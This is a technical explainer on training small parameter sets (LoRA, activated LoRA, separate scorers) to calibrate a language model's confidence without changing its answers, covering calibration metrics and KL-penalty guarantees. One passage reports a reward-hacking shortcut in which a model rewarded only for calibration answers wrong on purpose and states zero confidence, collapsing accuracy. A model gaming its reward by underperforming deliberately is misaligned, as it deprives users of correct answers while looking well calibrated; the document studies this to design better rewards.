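# Training a small set of parameters to calibrate a language model's confidence while keeping its answers fixed

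## Confidence, calibration and small-scale fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so people who rely on a model often want each answer to come with a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. This estimate can be wrong too. For example, a model asked who the third president of the United States was might answer "James Monroe" with a confidence of 0.95, when the correct answer is Thomas Jefferson.

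The name and the number are both wrong, and it is possible to train the model to change only the number. The user still gets the wrong president, but "James Monroe, 30%" is a reason to look the name up, and a program that handles thousands of answers can pass the doubtful ones to a person or a stronger model. Correcting the number may also be easier than correcting the name, because it requires only some sign that the answer is unreliable, rather than the missing fact. If the answers stay exactly the same, any tests already run on them remain valid. A method that keeps the answers the same is called answer-preserving. The base model, meaning the model before confidence training, still supplies the answers.

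Wrong answers with high confidence remain common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories for a confidence between 0 and 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a confidence above 80 and only 15 had one below 50. This is slightly weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is well calibrated, even though it reports 95% on all its wrong answers. Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to this in the audit's "clean" condition, where 97 of its answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 94.5, and 92 of them (94.8%) were right. In the "buried" condition, the average confidence in that band was nearly the same (93.5), but accuracy fell to 88.9%.

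Some models overstate their confidence and others understate it, so applying the same reduction to every model would not fix both. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), where the task was to name the author of a text, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models understated their confidence. Developers give buyers little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, examined the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases and found dozens of benchmark scores but no figure for how well confidence matched correctness.

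### Three readouts of confidence

There are three common ways to get a confidence out of a language model, and they can disagree about the same answer.

Token probability comes free with the answer. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and for a whole answer, made of $T$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$, one multiplies the probabilities that its tokens had when their turn came:

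$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{T-1}),$$

where every factor also depends on the question.

A model's probability for its answer works well as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token such as "B" and the alternatives are a few other letters. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities large models gave to lettered options closely matched how often those options were correct on a wide range of tests. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even their largest model was biased against that option.

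The method works less well for free text, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Monroe", "James Monroe" and "It was James Monroe" are the same answer, so its probability is split among them. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes out a diagnosis of stroke in one long sentence with a probability of 0.2%. The model may be nearly certain of the stroke, but the 0.2% is the probability of that exact sentence, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all the other sentences that give the same diagnosis. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Taking the $T$-th root of the product removes the penalty for length but doesn't account for the different wordings. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), by the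 same group, tested a length-normalised measure of this sort on a free-text version of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. The measure was poor at predicting which answers were correct, and it did not improve with stronger models.

Self-judgement gets round the wordings by asking a second question. The model sees the original question together with its own answer and a query such as "Is the proposed answer correct?", and the confidence is the probability of "yes" as a share of the two permitted replies:

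$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

A model can judge an answer of any length with a single token. Kadavath and colleagues called the probability it assigns to "True" as that token P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, their models mostly gave values near 50%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that on scientific questions, many models gave values near 100% for both right and wrong answers. A P(True) that stays near either value doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

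Stated confidence is a figure or phrase that the model writes as ordinary text, like the 95% in the opening example. Getting it requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works through any chat window. The figures tend to be round. In a comparison on GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences were often multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were. The two measures were about equally reliable in that comparison, with stated confidence often slightly better.

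Other comparisons give different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) sets some of them side by side. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better than probabilities estimated by sampling, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better on less common questions. Part of the disagreement comes from how confidence is measured, since the ranking of the two readouts can reverse with the protocol even when the answers are identical. A claim that some training "improves confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which readout it refers to. Self-judgement and stated confidence are convenient because both can be collected after the answer, in a separate request. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by showing the model its own full response and asking for a score or a verdict.

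### Calibration and its measures

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$ the model reports. Calibration is a property of many answers together. The 95% confidence on James Monroe does not show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model gets about one in twenty answers wrong at that level. Measuring calibration requires a graded set, which is a collection of questions with the model's own answers, each marked correct or incorrect.

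The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} w_k \, |\,\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\,|.$$

For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those (70%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. The grouping is obvious here because there are only two confidence values, but with real data researchers have to choose how to group the answers, and the ECE depends on their choice. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size and Kapoor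 and colleagues used ten intervals of equal width, so ECEs from different papers are not strictly comparable.

AUROC uses the same numbers to measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, 62 correct and 38 wrong answers make 2,356 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 20 = 840 of them and the two tie in 1,156, so the AUROC is (840 + 578) / 2,356, or about 0.60. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

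The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. The 100 answers above have a Brier score of 0.254.

Why bother with three measures? Consider a model that ignores the question and always reports its overall accuracy $a$. All its answers fall into one group, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. All its confidences tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is

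$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

This constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated by the definition, but it is useless for deciding which answer to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has taught a model anything about its own mistakes.

The Brier score catches the trick because it contains both qualities. The algebra takes two lines, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out in full. In a group where the model reports $p$ and a share $q$ of the answers is correct, the average squared error is

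$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration part, which measures how far the reported numbers are from the true frequencies. The second is the refinement part, which measures how mixed the groups are. It is zero if the answers within each group are all right or all wrong. It also equals $a(1-a) - \sum_k w_k (q_k - a)^2$, the constant forecaster's score minus a credit for groups whose accuracy differs from the average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a useful forecast has to score below the constant forecaster's score, so its credit must exceed its calibration part.

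In the example the calibration part is 0.028 and the refinement part 0.226. Here are the same 100 answers under four sets of confidences:

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to sixty, 0.6 to forty | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.254 |
| 0.7 to the same sixty, 0.5 to the same forty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.226 |
| 0.62 to all of them | 0 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| 1 to each correct answer, 0 to each wrong one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

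The constant forecaster in the third row scores better than the original model. Relabelling the two groups, as in the second row, makes the model score better than the constant forecaster, but only slightly, because the groups were not very different to begin with.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain the split between calibration and refinement using weather forecasting. A forecaster sorts days into bins and labels each bin, for example "70% chance of rain". Changing the labels can bring the calibration part to zero but leaves the refinement part unchanged. Reducing the refinement part requires better sorting, which takes knowledge of the weather. Calibration doesn't require that knowledge, because some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, so Foster and Hart conclude that calibration by itself is no test of expertise. The same distinction applies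 to corrections to a language model. Temperature scaling, which divides all output scores by one fitted number, only changes the labels when it is applied to a yes-or-no self-judgement. A method that trains parameters inside the network might also sort the answers better, which would raise AUROC and reduce the refinement part.

Splitting the Brier score into calibration and refinement also helps in interpreting published scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to fifteen models and collected stated confidences. Five models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A score above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367,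 does show miscalibration, because the refinement part can never exceed 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions and scored 0.103. With the same accuracy, always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so the model's confidences did distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some degree.

### Training a small part of the network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples. In its full form it may alter every weight, and large models have billions of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common way to avoid this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices beside it, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to the output:

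$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the researcher picks. In practice, a constant factor scales the added term. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model at the first training step.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in language models, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, about 0.4% of that number. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix and reduced the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the model runs no slower than before, and can later subtract it to recover the original matrix.

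The 0.4% parameter count is a poor guide to how much the adapter can change the model's behavior. Every input that passes through $W_0$ also passes through the adapter, so even a small adapter can change any answer the model gives. LoRA training uses few resources and is reversible, but it does not by itself keep the answers fixed.

Training a "subset" of parameters can mean three things, one of which is training an adapter, and each meaning supports different claims.

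LoRA trains new parameters alongside a model's frozen ones, and removing them restores the base model. A probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal activations, also adds new parameters. Researchers usually choose where to attach these parameters by convention, so success is weak evidence of where in the network confidence arises.

In another sense, the subset consists of existing components that somebody has chosen for training while the rest stay frozen. The choice can be a plain rule. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, and according to *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) these make up less than 0.1% of the parameters of BERT, an early language model. Or the choice can rest on a measurement: FishMask, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes it, estimates how much information each parameter carries about the task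 and trains only the top scorers. Either way one can write the training step with a mask $m_i$ that is 1 for a chosen parameter and 0 for any other, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) does:

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta \, m_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. This overwrites original weights, so whoever wants the base model back must have kept a copy.

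In the remaining sense, the mask itself is learned. Training determines which parameters take part and, in some methods, what values they get. One such method keeps the weights fixed and multiplies them by a pattern of zeros and ones learned for each task, so training only switches some weights off. Another, diff pruning, learns a mask under a penalty that keeps the number of changed weights small; *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (2025) lists diff pruning at 0.5% of the parameters.

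Surveys tend to group components chosen before training with masks learned during training, calling both "selective" fine-tuning. The difference matters when a researcher says that certain components control a model's confidence. The evidence may be an analysis made before training, or it may be a learned mask, in which case a different mask might have worked as well. SPT combines approaches by first measuring which weight matrices are most sensitive and then attaching LoRA adapters only to those.

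### Where the idea came from

Later work followed the pattern of two 2022 papers, which used models that are now several generations old. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the form of self-judgement described above and also trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question, graded them, and trained an added output on the results. They fine-tuned the entire network along with that output, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864.

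In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They collected the answers first, held them fixed, and scored only the stated confidence. The training labels were crude because the target for each answer was the model's accuracy on that type of problem. Even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence target because GPT-3 was bad at two-digit multiplication.

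They also compared the model with a constant forecaster, whose value was fixed on the training problems, a comparison that later work sometimes omits. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several correct answers, against 0.341 for the constant. On multiplication and division the model scored 0.155 against 0.153, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's. So the model had learned something that carried over to questions with several correct answers, but on multiplication and division the constant did at least as well.

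*Calibration-Tuning* combined work on self-judgement with LoRA, a fine-tuning method introduced in 2021. Kapoor and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 models to judge their own answers, using graded examples of those answers and updating only rank-8 adapters.

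## How the answers are kept unchanged

When a paper reports that confidence training left the answers unchanged, it may mean that the model writes the same text for every question, that it makes the same top choice, or only that its accuracy is the same. Accuracy is the easiest of these to report but the weakest evidence that the answers are unchanged. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and confidence training makes 8 of its right answers wrong and 8 of its wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but at least 16 answers have changed. The total is higher if any wrong answers were replaced by different wrong answers.

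Changes that cancel out like this are common even without training. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, stayed at 78.0%. But the model's chance of answering a given question correctly moved by 4.3 percentage points on average, after a correction for sampling noise, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

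The top choice is the option, or the next token, to which the model gives the highest probability. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable token, so the text stays the same if the top choice at every step does. Under sampling, the text can change even when the top choice doesn't. If training lowers the probability of "B" from 90% to 60%, "B" is still the top choice, but the model writes something else in 40% of its samples instead of 10%. Output corrections that preserve the order of the options therefore keep the top choice unchanged, but not sampled text.

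An answer-preserving method has to keep the text of each answer unchanged. Keeping the same average accuracy is not enough, because confidence training uses grades of the original answers. If an answer changes, its grade no longer applies, and the model has learned a confidence for an answer it no longer gives.

### Scoring a finished answer

The simplest way to do this is to let the base model finish its answer before anything trained for confidence comes into play. Write $\theta_0$ for the base weights and $\phi$ for the trained parameters. The answer $a$ to a question $q$ and its confidence $c$ are then

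$$a = f_{\theta_0}(q), \qquad c = g_{\phi}(q, a).$$

Training changes only $\phi$, which does not appear in the formula for $a$, so the answers stay the same even if training goes badly wrong. If the model samples its answers, the probability of each one also stays the same.

Kapoor and colleagues had the base model write its answers by greedy decoding, then had the adapted model judge them. When they tried this on 62 easy programming problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 27.4% with both the untrained and the trained judge, because both judges scored the same programs.

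The trained part can also be entirely separate from the language model. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) runs the finished text through the model once and feeds the final-layer hidden state (the vector of activations) at the last token to a linear classifier. The same run produces the token probabilities, so very little extra computation is needed.

CoCal, short for Companion Confidence Calibration, applies this separation while the model is still learning its main task through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, rewards each response according to how it compares with the others in its group. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate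 Learning*, saved the hidden states and the checker's marks from such a run and used them to train a companion, a separate network with four layers. The companion takes the final-layer state at the last token, joined to the average of the final-layer states over the whole response. It outputs a confidence, and its training minimises the squared difference between that confidence and the mark. The companion has its own weights and its output is never used in the reinforcement learning, so the language model is the same with or without it.

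On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B with a companion averaged 63.8% accuracy, the same as the GRPO-trained model alone. Its confidence had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. The companion took about 15 seconds to train and adds 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 0.37 seconds to generate. Ni and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on new responses from the finished model. This method doesn't change the answers either, but it required 14 hours of extra sampling and had a somewhat worse ECE of 0.120.

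CoCal keeps answers the same as those of the GRPO-trained model. The reinforcement learning that produced that model did change many answers, as intended. CoCal also requires access to hidden states, so it can't be used with most models that customers reach only through an API. It doesn't correct stated confidence either, so a user who asks the model for its confidence in the chat still gets the old, overconfident figure.

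The confidence also has to be requested separately, after the answer is complete, so that the request cannot affect it. If one prompt asks for both, the model reads different instructions before it starts to answer, which can change the answer even without training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on five kinds of mathematics test with and without a request for confidence in the prompt. The request lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4% for untrained Qwen3-8B and from 60.4% to 57.4% for the GRPO-trained version. In tests by Ni and colleagues, the accuracy of their own GRPO-trained model fell from 63.8% to 60.2%. Some of these benchmarks have only 30 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but accuracy fell in all three comparisons.

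### Switching the adapter on partway through

A second pass requires a lot of computation when the scorer is a LoRA adapter inside the model and the conversation is long. At each layer of a transformer, every token has a key and a value, two vectors that determine how strongly it influences later tokens and what information it passes to them. The server stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values. The adapted model then cannot use the base model's cache, so the server has to process the whole conversation again to get one confidence score.

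Activated LoRA removes most of this cost. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, apply the adapter only from a short marker onwards, which the server appends after the base model's answer. Let the marker begin at position $t^*$, let $X$ hold the tokens' hidden states, one row per token, and let $\Delta^K$ and $\Delta^V$ be the low-rank changes that the adapter makes to the key matrix $W^K$ and the value matrix $W^V$. Then

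$$K = \begin{bmatrix} X_{<t^*}\, W^K \\ X_{\ge t^*}\,(W^K + \Delta^K) \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} X_{<t^*}\, W^V \\ X_{\ge t^*}\,(W^V + \Delta^V) \end{bmatrix}.$$

The queries, the third set of vectors in attention, follow the same pattern.

Their Proposition 1 states that before the marker, all internal states of the adapted model are identical to the base model's. This is because each token's state in these models depends only on that token and the tokens before it. At the first layer, the tokens before the marker all pass through the base matrices, and their outputs depend only on tokens that do the same, so those outputs match the base model's. They are then the inputs to the second layer, where the same reasoning applies, and so on through the last layer. Since the answer comes before the marker, the adapter cannot affect it.

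The cache before the marker is therefore valid for both models. With $T$ cached tokens and $n$ new ones, activated LoRA needs on the order of $Tn$ operations to produce its first token, while ordinary LoRA needs on the order of $(T+n)^2$. With 10,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones (the marker and a few tokens around it), that is about 200,000 operations instead of 100 million. Real speedups are smaller because other parts of the processing don't shrink in proportion. Greenewald and colleagues timed seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, each with an adapter that wrote a 16-token evaluation of a 256-token answer. The adapter's part ran 2 to 7 times faster with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster for most models with the longest prompts.

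An ordinary adapter can change the keys and values of earlier tokens so that they hold the information needed for the judgement. An activated adapter leaves those tokens alone and must use the keys and values the base model computed. Greenewald and colleagues found that it sometimes needed a higher rank to compensate, though never above 32 in their experiments. Across seven benchmark tasks and four models, the median difference in accuracy between the two kinds of adapter was zero. IBM, where they work, has used the design for an adapter that reports how certain the model is of its answer.

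Proposition 1 applies only to the tokens before the marker. The keys and values for tokens generated with the adapter come from the adapted matrices, so the base model can't reuse that part of the cache. If the conversation continues, the server has to drop those tokens or process them again with the base weights. Otherwise, the adapter would affect the base model's next answer.

### Confining the training signal to the confidence

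Some developers want the model to learn during reinforcement learning to end its response with a calibrated confidence score. This trains the same weights to answer and to state confidence, so there is no finished base model to preserve. Researchers instead ask whether the confidence training lowers accuracy compared with reinforcement learning for correctness alone.

A badly chosen calibration reward can make a model's answers much less accurate. Suppose the only reward is the negative Brier score, $-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and states $p$ expects a reward of $-p(1-p)$. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0 gets a reward of 0, which is better unless $p$ is 0 or 1. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, call this the "calibrated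 but wrong" shortcut. They tested SaySelf, a method that in their comparison rewards only calibration, on Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy fell from 37.2% to 13.1% on their own test set, while its ECE of 0.060 was the best of all the methods. Accuracy doesn't always fall under this reward. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.3% to 55.0%, although a reward for correctness alone raised it to 66.6%.

Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer removes the incentive to fail on purpose. An honest attempt then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is never less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error. The RLCR method combines the two rewards this way. Yang and colleagues also have the base model answer every training question ten times before training. Training then penalises a wrong answer to any question the base model got right all ten times, and gives a bonus for a right answer to any question it got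 wrong all ten times. This discourages changes from right to wrong but encourages changes from wrong to right, so it protects accuracy without keeping the answers fixed.

RLCR still lost accuracy in the tests by Ma and colleagues. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 32.8%, against 40.0% for a GRPO-trained model that was also asked for its confidence. They trace such losses to a conflict between the two goals. For a given question, let $R$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\varphi$ be the response's confidence. An overconfident model has to lower its average confidence, and one way to do so is to make its high-confidence responses less probable. But if confidence carries any information, those are more often the right ones. In symbols, the inner product of the direction that improves accuracy and the direction that improves calibration is

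$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \varphi),$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss. (The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures distance by how much the model's output probabilities change.) For an overconfident model the derivative is positive. If the covariance is positive too, the product is negative, and a small step towards one goal is a step away from the other.

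The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but an overconfident model could also become better calibrated by getting more answers right. For squared error, including that possibility adds a term that makes the product zero or positive. The proof therefore covers only objectives that lower confidence towards a fixed value, and it may not fully explain RLCR's losses.

Ma and colleagues published their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), in March 2026. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a delimiter, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to the tokens before the delimiter, and the confidence reward only to the tokens after it. The confidence reward is $-|c - s|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and the target $s$ is halfway between the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of its group.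 If 6 of 8 responses to a problem are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one.

DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over the five mathematics benchmarks. Without the decoupling, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. The GRPO-trained model that was never asked for a confidence had 60.4% accuracy, so DCPO did not appear to reduce accuracy.

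Ni and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran DCPO themselves. Its average accuracy was 58.8%, against 63.8% for plain GRPO and 53.9% for RLCR. Part of the gap between DCPO and GRPO probably comes from the prompt, since asking the plain GRPO model for a confidence lowered its accuracy to 60.2%. The remaining 1.4 points are a minor difference on tests this small. It is unclear from the two reports whether DCPO lowers accuracy, and averages can't show how many individual answers it changes.

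The answers can be expected to change somewhat even when the reward is confined to the confidence tokens. The reward then doesn't directly make any answer token more or less probable, but the model computes answer and confidence tokens with the same weights, so an update that improves the confidence also alters the calculation behind the next answer. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the training counteracted these changes. In a variant of their method that learned confidence off-policy, meaning from responses the current model had not just produced, accuracy was only 56.3%. They attribute the drop to interference with reasoning the model had already learned.

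*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence as the probability of the answer token, such as the "B" at the end of a chain of reasoning. When the answer is wrong, training pushes that probability towards one divided by the number of options. Pushing it too far would make the model choose a different option, so Yaldiz and colleagues aim to keep it above that value. This preserves the answer only if the other options share the remaining probability about equally. With three options, for example, a token at 0.35 is above the minimum but less likely than one at 0.60. Yaldiz and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to GRPO's. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 92.8% to 93.7% on OpenBookQA, a science test, but fell from 81.8% to 79.2% on CommonsenseQA.

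Another experiment shows why protecting the final token isn't enough. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with a probability close to 1. The reasoning had in effect settled the answer before the model reached the final token, so training that disturbs the reasoning can change the answer even if the final step is unchanged.

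### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty acts on the answer tokens directly. It adds to the training loss a measure of how far the tuned model's next-token probabilities $q$ have moved from the base model's probabilities $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence at some token position is $e$, no token's probability there has changed by more than $\sqrt{e/2}$.

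This also limits when the top choice can change. The top token can lose at most $\sqrt{e/2}$ and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most

$$2\sqrt{e/2} = \sqrt{2e}.$$

The top token stays on top if its lead over every other token is more than twice the most that any probability can change. For $e = 0.02$, no probability changes by more than 0.1, so any lead above 0.2 is safe.

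| Divergence $e$ at one token | Largest possible move of a probability | Lead that guarantees the same top token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none |

The limit is close to the best possible. For a lead of 0.2, it guarantees that the answer stays the same while the divergence is below 0.02. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, moving them to an exact tie takes a divergence of 0.0201.

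The questions left unprotected are those where the model is nearly undecided, and answers to these questions also change most easily for other reasons. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that when the options of multiple-choice questions were reordered, changed answers were concentrated among questions where the two leading options had been close in probability. The gap between those two probabilities separated changed from stable answers with a median AUROC of 0.85, and the pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order.

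In practice the guarantee is weaker still, because training penalises the average divergence over many tokens. An average of 0.02 over a 100-token answer could mean a divergence of 0 at 99 tokens and 2 at the remaining one, and at 2 the inequality rules out nothing. One changed token can change the answer, because the model generates every later token from different text. The average also comes from the training questions, and the divergence may be larger on new ones. An operator could measure the divergence at every token in use, but this requires running the base model alongside the tuned one, in which case the base model could write the answer itself.

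Kapoor and colleagues' penalty has a looser limit. They refer to it as a KL term, but it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares $p$ and $q$ with their midpoint $m$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

Each distribution is half as far from the midpoint as from the other distribution, so the same value of $e$ allows twice the movement. A probability can move by up to $\sqrt{2e}$, so the most likely option is certain to stay the most likely only if it leads by more than $2\sqrt{2e}$, or 0.4 when $e = 0.02$. The loose limit did no harm in the experiments, because the base model wrote the answers. The penalty was kept because the confidence was much better calibrated with it.

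### How the guarantee fails in use

A method that preserves every answer in an experiment can still change answers in a product, most likely because the confidence score stays in the conversation. If the conversation now contains "James Monroe, 30%", that figure is part of the base model's input for the next question, so the next answer may change even though the model's weights haven't.

A confidence figure left in the context could change the model's later answers even if the model makes no sensible use of it. Zhang and colleagues found that as few as 10 tokens of meaningless text measurably changed which questions GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 got right. When they compared several kinds of irrelevant context on GPT-5.4, earlier questions and answers caused the largest average change. They did not test confidence figures, which are shorter than those exchanges but relevant to the preceding text.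 The remedy is to show the confidence to the user, or pass it to any program that needs it, and to leave it out of the text that the base model reads next.

Merging the adapter into the base weights also removes the guarantee that answers stay unchanged. Merging makes sense for an adapter meant to be always active, but a merged confidence adapter affects every token of the answer, and activated LoRA no longer has unadapted weights to use before the marker.

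The confidence may also decide which answer the user receives. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure that samples several responses to a question, adds up the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. Better-calibrated confidence will change some of the returned answers even if every sampled response stays the same. This may well improve the product, but test results for the base model's single answers no longer apply to what users get.

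### Testing for changed answers

For a separate scorer, a tester can do much of the checking without test questions. The tester confirms that the base model's weight files are identical before and after training, and that the adapter is off while the model writes its answer. For activated LoRA, the tester can compare the keys and values stored for tokens before the marker with the base model's.

If the tuned weights are used to generate the answers, the tester has to regenerate each response in full, including any reasoning, and not just the final token after the old reasoning. The report should give the number of answers whose text changed, the number whose meaning or chosen option changed, and the numbers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the example of 100 questions, a significance test on accuracy compares 8 changes in one direction with 8 in the other and finds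 no difference, even though 16 answers changed.

Some answers will change even if the training did nothing. Sampling is random, and even greedy decoding can vary, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its calculations and can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a study of language-model agents that fill in forms, found 70 and 77 changes of behaviour in two sets of repeated evaluations, more than the variation in the overall score suggested. As a control, the tester therefore needs to run the base model twice under the same conditions, count the differences, and compare that count with the number of differences between the base model and the tuned one. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this control. They drew mock "before" and "after" groups from the same undisturbed responses, measured how much the groups differed by chance, and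 subtracted that from the effect they had observed.

A test with only easy questions will show few changed answers, because the model's top option leads by a wide margin on nearly all of them. A better test includes many questions on which the base model's top two options are close, with results for those questions reported separately. Even if none of 300 randomly chosen answers changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. For a system that handles a million questions a day, that would be 10,000 changed answers a day.

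## Corrections at the output layer

The smallest trainable sets of parameters act on the last step of the model's calculation. The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A correction at this step can have as few as one parameter.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score $z_i$ by the same positive number $\tau$, the temperature, before the softmax:

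$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

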